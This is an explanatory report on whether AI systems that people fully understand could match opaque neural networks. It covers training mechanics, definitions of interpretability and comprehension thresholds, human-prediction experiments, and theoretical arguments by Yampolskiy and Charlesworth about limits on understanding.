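# Can an AI that people fully understand outperform one they cannot?

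## The question, and how learned systems come to be hard to understand

Most AI systems considered advanced in 2026 are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. An automatic procedure adjusts the weights until the program's outputs fit a body of examples. Engineers write the procedure but not the weights, and nobody can fully explain how a large network's weights produce its behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2, a model from the AI company Anthropic, is a current example. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026), the model formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, rewriting it so that a computer can check each step.

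Could a system that people do understand match or beat such a model, and what would have to be given up to build it? The question matters because people who understand how a system works can look for dangerous faults inside it before a test or an accident reveals them. If a system could be made understandable without losing anything else, there would be little reason to build any other kind. Otherwise, somebody has to decide how much performance to give up for understanding.

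In this report, a system is understandable if people can explain how it works to a stated standard, and opaque if they cannot, even when they can read every number in it. Setting the standard means deciding who must understand the system, which parts they must understand, and how deeply. The choice of people matters because a system might be too complex for one expert, for an organised team, or for any human effort. The most demanding standard, full understanding, requires an account of the whole system that lets people predict what it will do on new inputs and what will happen if they change one of its parts.

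### One training step by hand

Suppose a bus company wants to predict how many minutes a journey takes from the number of stops and the distance. A very small model will do, with three weights:

minutes = w₁ × stops + w₂ × kilometres + w₃

The weights start at arbitrary values, say 1, 2 and 0. For a journey of 4 stops and 3 kilometres, the model predicts 4 + 6 + 0 = 10 minutes. The bus actually took 15. The loss measures how wrong the prediction was. A common choice is the square of the error, here 25.

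Training repeats one step on many journeys, each time moving every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. By calculus, the loss changes with each weight at a rate of twice the error times whatever that weight multiplies. The error is 10 − 15 = −5, so the rates are −40 for the stops weight, −30 for the kilometres weight and −10 for the constant. The minus signs mean that raising the weights lowers the loss. The step multiplies these rates by a small number called the learning rate, here 0.01, and subtracts the results from the weights, which become 1.4, 2.3 and 0.1. The model now predicts 12.6 minutes for the same journey, and the loss has dropped from 25 to 5.76.

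Compute is the arithmetic that all this requires. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single additions, multiplications or similar operations on numbers with a decimal point. One prediction from the bus model takes 4 FLOP (two multiplications and two additions), and the correction takes about ten more. The compute needed for training grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of examples, which is why large models are expensive to train.

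Anyone can understand the bus model fully. The first weight is minutes per stop and the second is minutes per kilometre. Raising the first by 0.1 adds 0.4 minutes to the predicted time for every four-stop journey, whatever the distance.

A neural network consists of many sums of this kind, arranged in layers. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs, applies a simple bend to the result (a common one turns every negative number into zero), and passes the outcome to units in the next layer. Without the bend, the layers would collapse algebraically into one weighted sum with the same readable form as the bus model. Because of the bend, the effect of a weight depends on which other units came out at zero for that input, so there is no fixed "minutes per stop" to read off. Training works as before, with calculus giving a rate for every weight and the procedure nudging each one.

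Language models, the kind of network behind chatbots, predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Their loss is lower the more probability they gave to the token that came next. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI, published some of the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026. On text from OpenAI's own codebase that had been held back from training, GPT-3.5 (the basis of the original ChatGPT) had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Recent models are below 0.8, and one at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. If the loss is calculated with the natural logarithm, as is usual, 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, and 0.76 means 47%.

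Those look like small differences for such a change in what the models can do, and loss is an imperfect measure of capability. Pachocki himself notes that letting a model reason step by step before it answers makes it far more capable without lowering its loss. He also notes that nobody knows how low the loss can go, because nobody knows how much of a text is predictable even in principle. In PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, researchers at Google DeepMind say that a low score does not prove accuracy, and Microsoft's AI chief says that scores from different laboratories are not directly comparable. Loss works best for comparing two models on the same data, before anyone has added reasoning or other later training. That is a useful setting for comparing an understandable model with an opaque one.

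### The training code and the trained network

People mostly understand the process that produces a large network. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that a programmer needs fewer than 100 lines of code to define a network that learns to recognise objects in photographs. An ordinary university course teaches what those lines do. After training, the network's millions of weights hold everything it has learned about cats, dogs and chairs.

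The owner of a trained network can print its weights, run it on any image and record what every unit does. In that sense a complete description exists, yet Lillicrap and Kording write that neither they nor anyone they know feels able to say how the network tells a cat from a dog. They suggest a demanding test of understanding, which nobody could pass in 2019. Someone with a good language for describing how trained networks work could use it to write a powerful image recogniser as ordinary code, without any training.

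Their explanation depends on how far a skill can be compressed. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, and a player who follows three rules will never lose one. In Go, the number of possible games has about 10⁴⁸ digits, and they estimate that even the reasonably probable games number around 10¹⁶⁰⁰. A rule that eliminated half of those would hardly help. Good play does seem to follow rules of a sort, but any short list of them leaves out much of what a player needs, and writers of instruction books have long tried to condense the game without much success. Recognizing photographs is similarly hard to compress. Engineers had managed to shrink networks for ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, to about 100,000 free parameters but not readily further, and a list of 100,000 numbers is no more readable than a list of millions.

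Lillicrap and Kording argue that a skill resists compression because much of what a capable system learns consists of particular facts. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, clowns and children hold them, and red ones appear in a famous song. No short formula generates facts like these, so they have to come from the world through the training data. The code can stay short because the facts aren't written into it.

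Temperature and pressure describe a gas very well even though nobody tracks every atom. Lillicrap and Kording argue that averaging is safe there because the atoms are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past. The same approach may not work for brains, where each cell may be unique and may carry the effects of a lifetime. Their argument seems to apply to trained weights too, though how far is an empirical question. They do not claim a proof, and they allow that people may one day understand an ImageNet network, that it may be impossible, or that only some future machine will manage it. Their standard for understanding is a description of the trained network that is short enough for one person to communicate to another and good enough to build from. Their evidence that nobody had met this standard as of 2019 is mostly the word of practitioners.

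In 2026 there was still a gap between the training procedure and its product, at a much larger scale. Pachocki writes that most techniques in modern AI build on a simpler and "less interpretable process", the training of a predictor on a very large body of text, though from outside AI may look like ordinary software with a separate technique for each ability. OpenAI wrote its own training code and had tracked the loss for years, but understanding the code did not let even the people who wrote it foresee what the trained network would be able to do. Pachocki says it was not clear beforehand that abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics would appear at the losses where they did, and he does not know which abilities the next drop in loss will bring.

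### Design and search

Many engineered systems are very complicated but not opaque in this way. A car has thousands of parts, yet mechanics understand cars. In *Search versus design*, Alex Flint (2020) attributes the difference to how engineers arrive at a system.

An engineer designs something by building it up from materials whose properties are already known and repeatedly reorganising the work into pieces that are easy to describe. Flint calls these two activities construction and factorization. For example, a programmer writes tangled code that works, then separates out one chunk and labels it as a function that returns the smallest number in a list. The programmer can then forget the chunk's details and remember only the label. Flint calls such a label a helpful story, meaning one that is both simple and accurate. A story is simple if it is easy for a human who already has certain concepts,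 which is not the same as being short. It is accurate if a person can treat it as the whole truth without being harmed or surprised. Design produces the thing and its story together, and a designer will reject a working version that no such story fits.

Search produces a system without producing an explanation of how it works. The engineer specifies a score, and an automatic process tries candidates and keeps whatever scores better. The bus model's training step is a small search of this kind, with the loss as the score. The loss does not reward a network for having parts that a person could label. Flint argues that most of the networks that could do a given job have no such parts, so a search that does not select for them will almost certainly produce a network without them, and would drift toward one even if it started from a network that had them.

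People designed the hundred lines of training code. The code uses much longer software libraries, but people wrote those too, function by function, with a description of what each function does.

Flint's main example is sorting a list of whole numbers. However many test lists a trained network sorts correctly, the tests alone don't guarantee that it will correctly sort longer lists or larger numbers. To get that guarantee, a person would have to take the network apart, work out what each piece does, write that down as ordinary code, and check whether the code sorts correctly. Most of that work is already done for a sorting program that somebody designed. Flint admits that the example is lopsided, because good sorting programs exist. Engineers use search because it solves problems they cannot solve by design, such as telling cats from dogs in photographs.

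Flint defines a comprehensible artifact as one made of parts that are themselves comprehensible, with only a limited amount of unexplained glue at each level. A car meets this definition, but a searched network that labels pictures "cat" or "dog" does not, because nobody knows how to divide it into clean parts at every level. Flint accepts that it is helpful to describe the network simply as taking in a picture and giving out a label, but that description leaves out the parts.

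The distinction between design and search is less sharp than this suggests. Evolution is a search, and it produced animals with hearts, bones and stomachs, which people can identify and partly explain. Flint acknowledges this and suggests that it happens because a genome can hold only so much information, which favours bodies made of separable parts. If so, a search under the right kind of pressure can produce something more orderly than it needs to be to score well. Even so, biologists have studied trees for centuries and still don't fully understand them. Flint would like to automate design, so that a computer produces both a system and an explanation of how it works, and improves with more compute, as search does. In 2020 nobody, including Flint, knew how to do that.

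### Three readings of "outperform"

If a laboratory builds an understandable language model and tests whether it outperforms an opaque one, the result depends largely on what the two models must have in common.

One way to compare an AI that people fully understand with one they cannot is to train both with the same number of FLOP and see which has the lower loss. A company that pays for the computers will usually care about this comparison. It will also care about the cost of running the finished model, which can favor a different choice.

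The two AIs might be the same size, meaning they have the same number of weights. Size limits how much a network can store and how much memory it occupies. It doesn't determine how much compute training uses, because a small model can be trained for a very long time. Size also depends on which weights are counted. A network with most of its weights set to zero is small if only the nonzero weights count, but it may still take as much compute to train as a full one.

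Alternatively, the two models might share nothing. If the understandable model may be built at any cost, its builders can spend whatever they like, including decades of human labour, and only the final performance matters. The comparison must still specify which opaque model to beat, because beating one that already exists is much easier than beating the best one that anyone could build with an equally unlimited budget.

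Whether an understandable model can match an opaque one can depend on whether compute is limited. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an opaque model reaches a loss of 0.91 on a certain compute budget, while an understandable one reaches 0.95 on the same budget and needs ten times the compute to reach 0.91. The understandable model can match this particular opaque model if compute is unlimited, but its disadvantage is 0.04 of loss at equal compute, or a factor of ten in compute at equal loss.

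None of this matters for tic-tac-toe, because a player who follows three rules never loses. Following them takes almost no computation, and no opaque system can improve on that. The verdicts can differ only where nobody has written down a best method, as with Go, photographs and text. In those fields, any fixed system used for comparison also goes out of date. An understandable model with a loss of 0.91 on OpenAI's data would have matched GPT-4, but OpenAI's newer models are already below 0.8.

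## What "too complex to understand" can mean

Whether people understand a system depends on who they are and how much time they have to study it. A program that baffles one engineer for a morning may be clear to a department of fifty after a year.

A system can be too complex to understand at three thresholds. A system past the expert threshold is too complex for any one expert. A system past the team threshold is also too complex for an organised team, even if the members divide the work and explain their findings to one another. A system past the absolute threshold is beyond any human effort, however many people take part. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy defines incomprehensible AI in roughly this last sense.

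The threshold for "too complex to understand" is not definite until someone sets an effort limit, a scope and a test. The effort limit for an expert might be an afternoon or a career. The scope might be one output (why did the bank's model refuse this applicant?), one behaviour (how does it treat applicants with no credit history?) or the whole system. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) treats scope as a gradual scale that runs from explanations of single predictions, through explanations for groups of similar inputs, to explanations of the whole network.

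People might test their understanding of a system by predicting its output by hand, explaining what its parts do, or foreseeing the effect of changing one part. One person can pass all of these tests on the whole bus model within a few minutes. With larger systems, people who pass one test often fail another.

The right standard of understanding also depends on its purpose. *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* (Doran, Schulz and Besold, 2017) compares how a doctor talks to a patient and to colleagues. The patient hears a diagnosis and a few high-level findings, while the colleagues get a technical account they can check. The paper also counts a system as opaque if its owner keeps its workings secret. Complexity doesn't cause that kind of opacity, since the owner could end it by publishing the code.

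### Definitions from machine learning and philosophy

Machine-learning researchers often call a model interpretable without saying what they mean. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, criticized this and distinguished several meanings of the word, including three kinds of transparency: simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency.

A model as a whole is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, do every calculation behind the prediction. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but argues that human limits keep the disagreement within several orders of magnitude. That range is still wide, since a working year is little more than three orders of magnitude longer than an hour. He also concludes that no type of model is understandable by nature, because a linear model with enough inputs, an unwieldy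 list of rules or a deep decision tree may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

Decomposability requires every part of a model, meaning each input, parameter and calculation, to have an intuitive explanation, as "minutes per stop" does in the bus model. A model whose inputs mean nothing to people is not decomposable, however simple its arithmetic. Lipton warns that these explanations can mislead. The weight that links vaccination to the risk of flu may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity. Someone who reads that weight as the effect of the vaccine could think the vaccine raises the risk when it lowers it.

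Lipton's algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on unseen data, but they have no such guarantee for deep neural networks. OpenAI's inability to foresee what its own models would learn to do is consistent with that lack of a guarantee. Lipton adds that humans have none of these forms of transparency.

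Later writers kept Lipton's terms but changed the meaning of algorithmic transparency. In *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020), it means understanding the procedure by which the finished model turns an input into an output, such as finding the most similar past case and copying its label. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses the term in much the same way, and keeps its decision trees simulatable by capping their depth. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the three notions as nested levels, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This is not true under Lipton's definitions, because a person could work through a tiny network by hand even if nobody can say how its training would go on other data, and could calculate a formula with inputs called *a*, *b* and *c* without knowing what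 they stand for.

*Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that no specific protocol exists for measuring simulatability or decomposability. Its survey tested simulatability with multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and decomposability with questions about how the formula behaves as one variable changes within a range.

Philosophers of science met the same problem in computer simulation, where a machine carries out far more steps than anyone can follow. Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all the elements relevant to knowing the process. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Opacity that is not essential can therefore end when people study the process and return when they forget what they learned. Essential opacity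 to every human corresponds to the absolute threshold.

Humphreys's definition specifies who is trying to know something and when, which Lipton's definitions leave implicit. It helps less with the team threshold, because it does not settle whether a group can know something that no member knows alone. It also depends on what counts as "relevant". Someone who only wants the bus to arrive on time may not care about any particular weight in a large network, but someone looking for a hidden fault cannot rule out any of the weights beforehand.

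### A decision tree at four depths

A decision tree is a chart of yes-or-no questions. Each answer leads to another question or to a leaf, which holds the model's output. If every path has the same number of questions, adding one more to each path doubles the number of leaves. Suppose a person needs a minute to read one leaf and the path to it, and works 2,000 hours a year.

| Depth | Leaves | Time to read them all | Questions behind one output |
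|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 32 minutes | 5 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 8.7 person-years | 20 |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 9.2 million person-years | 40 |
| 60 | 1.2 billion billion | 9.6 trillion person-years | 60 |

One person could read the smallest tree in about half an hour. The depth-20 tree would take one person most of a decade, but a team of 100 could finish it in just over a month. At depth 40, 100,000 people would need 92 years. At depth 60, all eight billion people alive would need about 1,200 years.

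Setting a limit on effort lets us locate each threshold. An expert with one year can read a tree of depth 16. A team of 1,000 people with ten years can read one of depth 30. All of humanity, reading full time for a century, can read one of depth 56. The team puts in 10,000 times the expert's effort but gains only 14 levels. Large organisations can understand bigger systems than individuals can, but when each level doubles the complexity, adding people does not raise the threshold much.

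The table also shows that whether a model is too complex to understand depends on the scope. Anyone can trace one output of the depth-60 tree by answering 60 questions, which might take a few minutes, but understanding every leaf is past the absolute threshold. Lipton noted that the size of a tree can grow much faster than the length of one prediction, and suggested that simulatability may need two versions for that reason.

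Most real trees are lopsided and much smaller than their depth would allow. The usual training methods only create a leaf if at least one training example ends up there, so a full tree of depth 40 would need more than a trillion examples.

### Why reading is not enough

The expert who spends 8.7 years on the depth-20 tree will have forgotten most of the leaves by the end. Similarly, *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* says that a person cannot work out a model's decision by thought when the model has a very large number of rules, even if each rule is simple.

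A reader would begin to understand a lending model if they found a pattern in its million leaves. The leaves might reduce to "refuse if debts exceed half of income", plus 40 exceptions. The reader could then use the rule and its exceptions instead of the tree. Without such a pattern, reading every leaf only gives the reader a longer and longer list. Lillicrap and Kording's argument about Go and photographs suggests that many capable systems have no such pattern.

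Predicting the effect of a change to a decision tree also takes more than reading it. Changing one leaf affects only the inputs that reach it, but changing the question at the top may send some inputs down a different branch. To predict the result, someone has to know which inputs those are and how the new branch handles them.

Even so, a tree is easy to divide among a team, because each reader can take a branch and ignore the others. But most machines and programs have parts that affect one another. A system of 1,000 modules has 1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500 pairs of modules. If each module and each pair takes an hour to understand, the modules take half a person-year and the pairs take 250 person-years. At the same rate, the roughly 166 million groups of three would take 83,000 person-years.

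Engineers avoid this problem by designing systems in which most pairs of modules don't interact. If each module exchanges data with only five others, there are 2,500 pairs to study, which would take little more than a person-year. Flint's requirement of limited glue between parts has this effect. Training by search doesn't ensure that interactions are limited, and the programmer Wei Dai has guessed that a human-level AI trained only for capability would have too many interacting modules for any team to understand.

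So the team threshold depends less on a system's size than on whether it divides into parts that can be described briefly and accurately. A team can understand an enormous system if each member can rely on such descriptions of everyone else's parts, but without them it may fail to understand a much smaller one.

### Understanding that no single person has

Large operating systems are a good test case because people wrote them, yet no individual knows the whole of one. Zhang and colleagues define interpretability as the ability to provide explanations in terms that a human understands. They consider the Linux source code interpretable by this definition, although it might overwhelm a developer. They also consider deep decision trees and linear models with very many inputs interpretable, while accepting that nobody could simulate these mentally. Their definition requires that the parts can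 be explained, but it doesn't limit how much effort that may take.

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, has tens of millions of lines of code. An expert reading 1,000 lines an hour would need 15 years of full-time work to read, say, 30 million lines, and other developers would rewrite much of the code in that time. Linux is therefore past the expert threshold for any reasonable effort limit. The developers as a group understand much more of it, because different people maintain different parts. For most of the code, somebody can explain what it does and predict fairly well what a change they make will do.

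Linux developers can explain the kernel's parts and usually foresee what a change will do, but they cannot always predict how the system will behave on new inputs, which full understanding also requires. For example, a security flaw known as Dirty COW was discovered in 2016 after about nine years in the kernel, even though anyone could read the code during that time. The flaw arose from the timing of two memory operations, and an attacker could exploit it by running both at once. If nobody counts as understanding Linux, the standard is probably too strict to be useful for AI. A more practical standard would set limits on how often, and in which matters, predictions may fail.

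The classification of finite simple groups is a comparable case in mathematics. These groups are the building blocks of all finite symmetries, much as prime numbers are the building blocks of whole numbers. The theorem lists them all, in 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. About a hundred mathematicians contributed to the proof, which runs to many thousands of pages in several hundred articles.

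A mathematician can use a result from one of those articles without reading its proof, provided that the statement is exact and the proof is right. This lets a community hold an argument too long for any one member, but the community can also be mistaken about what it has proved. Daniel Gorenstein, who led much of the effort, announced in 1983 that the classification was complete, but the treatment of one class of groups had a serious gap. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed it in 2004 with more than a thousand further pages. Mathematicians have been rewriting the proof as a connected series of books since the 1990s, partly because the people who know how the pieces fit together are getting old. In Humphreys's terms, a proof that is open to a community today may become opaque to its successors, even if the text stays the same.

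In both examples, the makers wrote explanations as they worked, in the form of comments, manuals, lemmas and definitions. A trained neural network comes with no such explanations, so a team that starts from its weights has to find the parts before it can divide them among its members.

### How well people predict what models do

Experiments give some idea of how complex a model can be before ordinary people with little time can't follow it. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed an arithmetic check and said they had really tried. Each person worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum like the bus model, converted into a probability) and a neural network with a handful of units. The tree was a flow chart, and the other models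 were worksheets with a blank for every product and sum. The inputs had names such as *a* and *b*, so general knowledge didn't help.

After calculating the model's answer, the participants saw the same input with one number slightly changed and had to say what the model would answer now. They could look at their earlier workings but had no blanks to fill in with new ones. Predicting the effect of a changed input is easier than predicting the effect of a change to the model itself. All the answers were yes or no, so someone guessing would get each question right about half the time and both right about a quarter of the time.

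| Model | Right on the first input | Right on the changed input | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Small neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

The network's 54% is not clearly better than guessing. Some people spent more than 30 minutes on it, although a computer would finish the same calculation in far less than a thousandth of a second. Slack and colleagues suggest that people struggle with models that need more than about 100 operations. But only the neural networks in the study needed that many, so the difficulty may be specific to networks. Some participants may also have misunderstood the worksheets, and trained engineers would presumably do better.

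Simulatability, meaning that a person can work through a model's calculation by hand, is a sensible standard for small models because a person who works through a short calculation usually sees what it is doing. That benefit disappears when the calculation is long. A language model with a billion weights performs roughly two billion operations to produce one token, which would take a person 63 years at one operation per second without sleep. A thousand people could share the arithmetic and finish in 23 days of non-stop work, but they would know which token came out without knowing why.

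Displaying a model's workings does not always help people either. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two inputs (number of bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and people saw either its weights or only its price estimate. The models gave the same rounded price for every apartment on which all the groups were compared, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

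People who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at predicting the model's output. Those who saw the weights of the eight-input model, which is barely more complicated than the bus model, were the worst, behind even people who saw no weights.

The experiments also included an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced the apartment far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not, even though the cause was on their screen. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload. In their last experiment, they told some participants that the apartment was unusual, and the difference between the groups essentially disappeared. The participants were lay people who spent a few minutes on each apartment, so the result is weak evidence about professionals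 who study a model for weeks. It does suggest that being able to see every number in a model is a poor measure of understanding it.

People can also predict very well what a system will do without knowing anything about how it works. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026), Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this with 1,250 people and 25 algorithms that rank political posts in a social media feed. Each person saw a feed ranked by one algorithm, practised with feedback, and then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would place higher.

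Popowski and colleagues expected that people could predict an algorithm's output only if the algorithm met three conditions. Its idea had to come easily to mind, the idea had to form one coherent concept, and people had to apply that concept in the same way as the algorithm. Participants were right 85% of the time for algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% of the time for the rest. A ranking by writing quality, as scored by a large language model, was among the predictable ones. Predictions were close to guesswork for a ranking by the share of commas in a post's punctuation, although a beginner could program it.

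The researchers themselves decided which algorithms met the conditions, and they designed some of the others to be awkward. Still, the least predictable algorithm in the favoured group scored 79.6%, well above the highest score outside it, 61.6%. Although a language model is opaque by any standard that concerns its parts, people could predict most of its rankings because it was doing something they could do themselves. Predicting only ordinary cases is therefore a weak test of understanding. The participants could not have known what the model would do with a post unlike any they had seen, or what would happen if somebody altered its weights.

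Some people predicted well with the wrong idea of how posts were ranked. Many who saw posts ranked by likes thought that retweets, replies or views mattered, but their predictions were still good because popular posts tend to have many of all four.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) directly compared prediction and explanation. Its 200 participants looked at wavy lines that a simulated AI sorted into two classes by whether one short stretch held a peak or a valley. Natural-looking wobbles elsewhere in the line hid that stretch. A coloured overlay was meant to show it, and the researchers varied the overlay's accuracy between groups. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the class of 20 new lines.

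With a fully correct overlay, the average score was 69%, and 23 of the 51 people in the group got at least 16 of the 20 right. When the researchers asked those 23 what the AI was looking for, 12 named the peaks and valleys, nine described something else, and two reported no pattern. Some may have learned to use the overlay without understanding the rule, and others may have understood it but found it hard to put into words. But 12 of the 14 people who named the rule also predicted well.

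People's beliefs about their own understanding were even less reliable. In the group with the least accurate overlay, the average score was 52.5%, barely above chance, yet 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. The study by Baer and colleagues used no real AI, and the median participant finished it in about 12 minutes. Experts with more time might judge their own understanding more accurately, but it would be unwise to accept anyone's claim to understand a system without testing that understanding.

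### Which definition suits which purpose

A person who wants to contest a decision needs to understand one output. Slack and colleagues give the example of a defence lawyer whose client has received a high risk score from a computer. The lawyer should be able to check the calculation and argue about how small changes in the client's record would change the score. The right standard here is simulatability, meaning that one non-specialist can work through the calculation within a few hours.

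Somebody who uses a feed or a search engine every day can manage with good predictions of its ordinary behaviour, without knowing anything about its parts. An auditor who suspects that a lending model penalises certain neighbourhoods needs decomposability, at least for the relevant inputs. A firm that retrains its model every night without supervision has more use for algorithmic transparency in Lipton's original sense, because nobody can inspect a model that has not been trained yet.

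Finding dangerous faults in a powerful system requires more understanding. Such faults may appear only on rare inputs, so success on ordinary cases is weak evidence that there are none, and engineers repairing a fault must know what else the repair will change. That requires something close to full understanding, though perhaps with a stated allowance for the kind of surprises Linux developers accept. The team threshold is the fair limit on effort, because the companies that build these systems employ large teams and can pay them for years. The expert threshold would be too strict here, since it would exclude Linux. It is better suited to cases where one person must take responsibility for a decision, such as a doctor acting on a model's advice. The absolute threshold matters mainly for deciding whether trying to understand a system is worthwhile at all.

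## Whether a capable system could be beyond human understanding in principle

Nobody could read every leaf of a depth-60 decision tree, but people might still understand the tree if a short rule generated its leaves. The same is true of a trained network. To prove that a network is beyond human understanding in principle, one would have to show that no number of people could ever find and use an adequate account of it. Several proofs seem to come close to showing this, but each either assumes a stricter standard than full understanding or concerns systems that may be quite unlike the ones that training produces.

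### Minds with too many states

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, calls an AI incomprehensible if, for some of its decisions, no human can completely understand any 100% accurate explanation. One decision that nobody can fully understand is therefore enough to make a system incomprehensible. The depth-60 tree is comprehensible under this definition, which concerns single outputs, because 60 questions explain any one of them.

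Yampolskiy gives the example of a neural network that approves or refuses mortgages based on a hundred facts about the applicant. Reporting all hundred facts and every weight would be accurate but useless. If the report gave only the two most important facts, it would be clear but inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed and might have changed the decision. He concludes that an explanation becomes less comprehensible as it becomes more accurate. An AI could limit itself to decisions it can explain, but he points out that it would then sometimes miss the best decision.

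A decision can have a short, fully accurate explanation, depending on the network and the applicant. If the applicant's debts are so large that the network would refuse the loan whatever the other 99 facts were, then the bank refused because the debts were too large.

Yampolskiy's most general argument uses the pigeonhole principle: if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole. A human mind has a finite number of possible states, while a designed mind could have any number. If a machine has more possible states than a person's mind, the person must represent at least two of its states in the same way. Yampolskiy infers that people can never fully understand some minds. The argument would apply to groups too, since even everyone alive together has finitely many states.

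But a person can understand a machine without having a separate mental state for each of its states. A binary counter is a row of on-off switches that adds one at every step, and with enough switches it has more states than any brain. The first switch flips at every step, and each later switch flips on every second flip of the one before it. Anyone who knows this rule can work out the position of any switch at any step and what happens if one jams (the switches after it stop moving), which meets the standard of full understanding. The pigeonhole argument works only for a machine whose behaviour follows no usable rule, and the number of states doesn't show whether there is one.

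Yampolskiy also suggests that people could not grasp a concept that required an IQ above 250, since nobody has scored that high, and notes that human short-term memory holds about seven items. But IQ scores rank people against one another and do not measure how hard an idea is. People also get around their limited short-term memory by writing things down and dividing the work, as the mathematicians who classified the finite simple groups did. Yampolskiy accepts that with infinite time people could in theory follow what a superintelligence computes, so this part of his case is about how much effort understanding would take.

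Yampolskiy also appeals to Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which implies that any consistent formal system of the usual kind that includes basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. He treats an explanation as a proof that a decision is correct. For example, a proof that giving up the queen forces checkmate in 12 moves would explain a chess program's decision to do so. He argues from the theorem that some decisions have no explanation.

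That may hold for the claim that a decision was right. But there is always a proof of what the machine did, because a computation that ends in a decision takes finitely many steps, and a list of those steps proves that they led to the decision. The list may be far too long for anyone to read.

### Counting the short descriptions

Yampolskiy compares explanation to data compression, because a useful explanation has to be shorter than the model and still keep everything relevant to the decision. Simple counting limits how often compression can succeed. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, where a bit is a 0 or a 1. Descriptions are strings of bits too, and the number of them shorter than n − c bits is

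1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ − 1

Each description can stand for only one string, so fewer than 1 in 2ᶜ strings of n bits have a description shorter than n − c bits. For example, if n = 20 and c = 10, there are 1,048,576 strings but only 1,023 descriptions shorter than 10 bits, so fewer than one string in 1,024 has such a description. A different description language can change which strings have short descriptions, but it can't raise this limit.

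A network with a billion 16-bit weights is a string of 16 billion bits, and hardly any strings of that length have a much shorter description. If the weights were random, the network would almost certainly be too complex for people to understand. But training doesn't choose weights at random, so a trained network may be one of the few with a much shorter description.

A trained network can have a short description and still be opaque. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, learned chess from only the rules and games against itself. In principle, a file containing the rules, the training code and the starting point of the random-number generator would be enough to regenerate all its weights, if the computers repeated every step exactly. That file would be far shorter than the list of weights, but it would not help anyone understand how AlphaZero plays.

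People can also understand a network without a description that reproduces every bit of it. For example, reordering the 1,000 units in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the network's output, so listing them in a standard order saves about 8,500 bits. A description could leave out much more if small errors were acceptable.

Most conceivable systems have no short description, so expecting one for a trained network requires a reason based on its training or its task. Lillicrap and Kording's point about particular facts is a reason to expect that much of what a network learns cannot be described briefly.

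### What Charlesworth proved

Yampolskiy also cites a theorem by the computer scientist Arthur Charlesworth. *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (Charlesworth, 2014) explains it in terms of halting problems, which are questions of whether a given program eventually stops or runs forever. Many mathematical questions can take this form. For example, a short program can search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and stop if it finds one. Proving the theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years, amounts to proving that this program never stops.

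The theorem concerns an agent A, which may be a person, a group or a machine, and software S that tries to solve halting problems. Suppose that for every program anyone might give to S, A can give a correct formal proof of whether S answers wrongly, and of what S answers if it answers at all. Then A can also give a correct formal proof that S lacks A's ability to solve halting problems. Both A and S may make mistakes, and A may even be wrong about everything unrelated to S.

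The proof uses a contrary program built out of S. This program runs S on the question of whether the program itself will stop, then does the opposite of S's answer. It runs forever if S answers that it will stop, and stops if S answers that it will run forever. If S never answers, the program waits forever. S therefore gives a wrong answer or none. By assumption, A can prove whether S's answer is wrong, and so work out whether the contrary program stops. A can therefore solve at least one problem that S cannot.

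Suppose S is an exact simulation of A. S then has all of A's ability, so A cannot have the required knowledge of S. To turn this into a limit on self-understanding, Charlesworth needs a further premise, based on a remark by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, that fully understanding something requires being able to make deductions about a program that accurately simulates it. If the premise is true, no agent can fully understand itself. If no program accurately simulates the agent, the premise rules out full understanding directly, and if one does, the theorem applies. Charlesworth takes no position on the premise.

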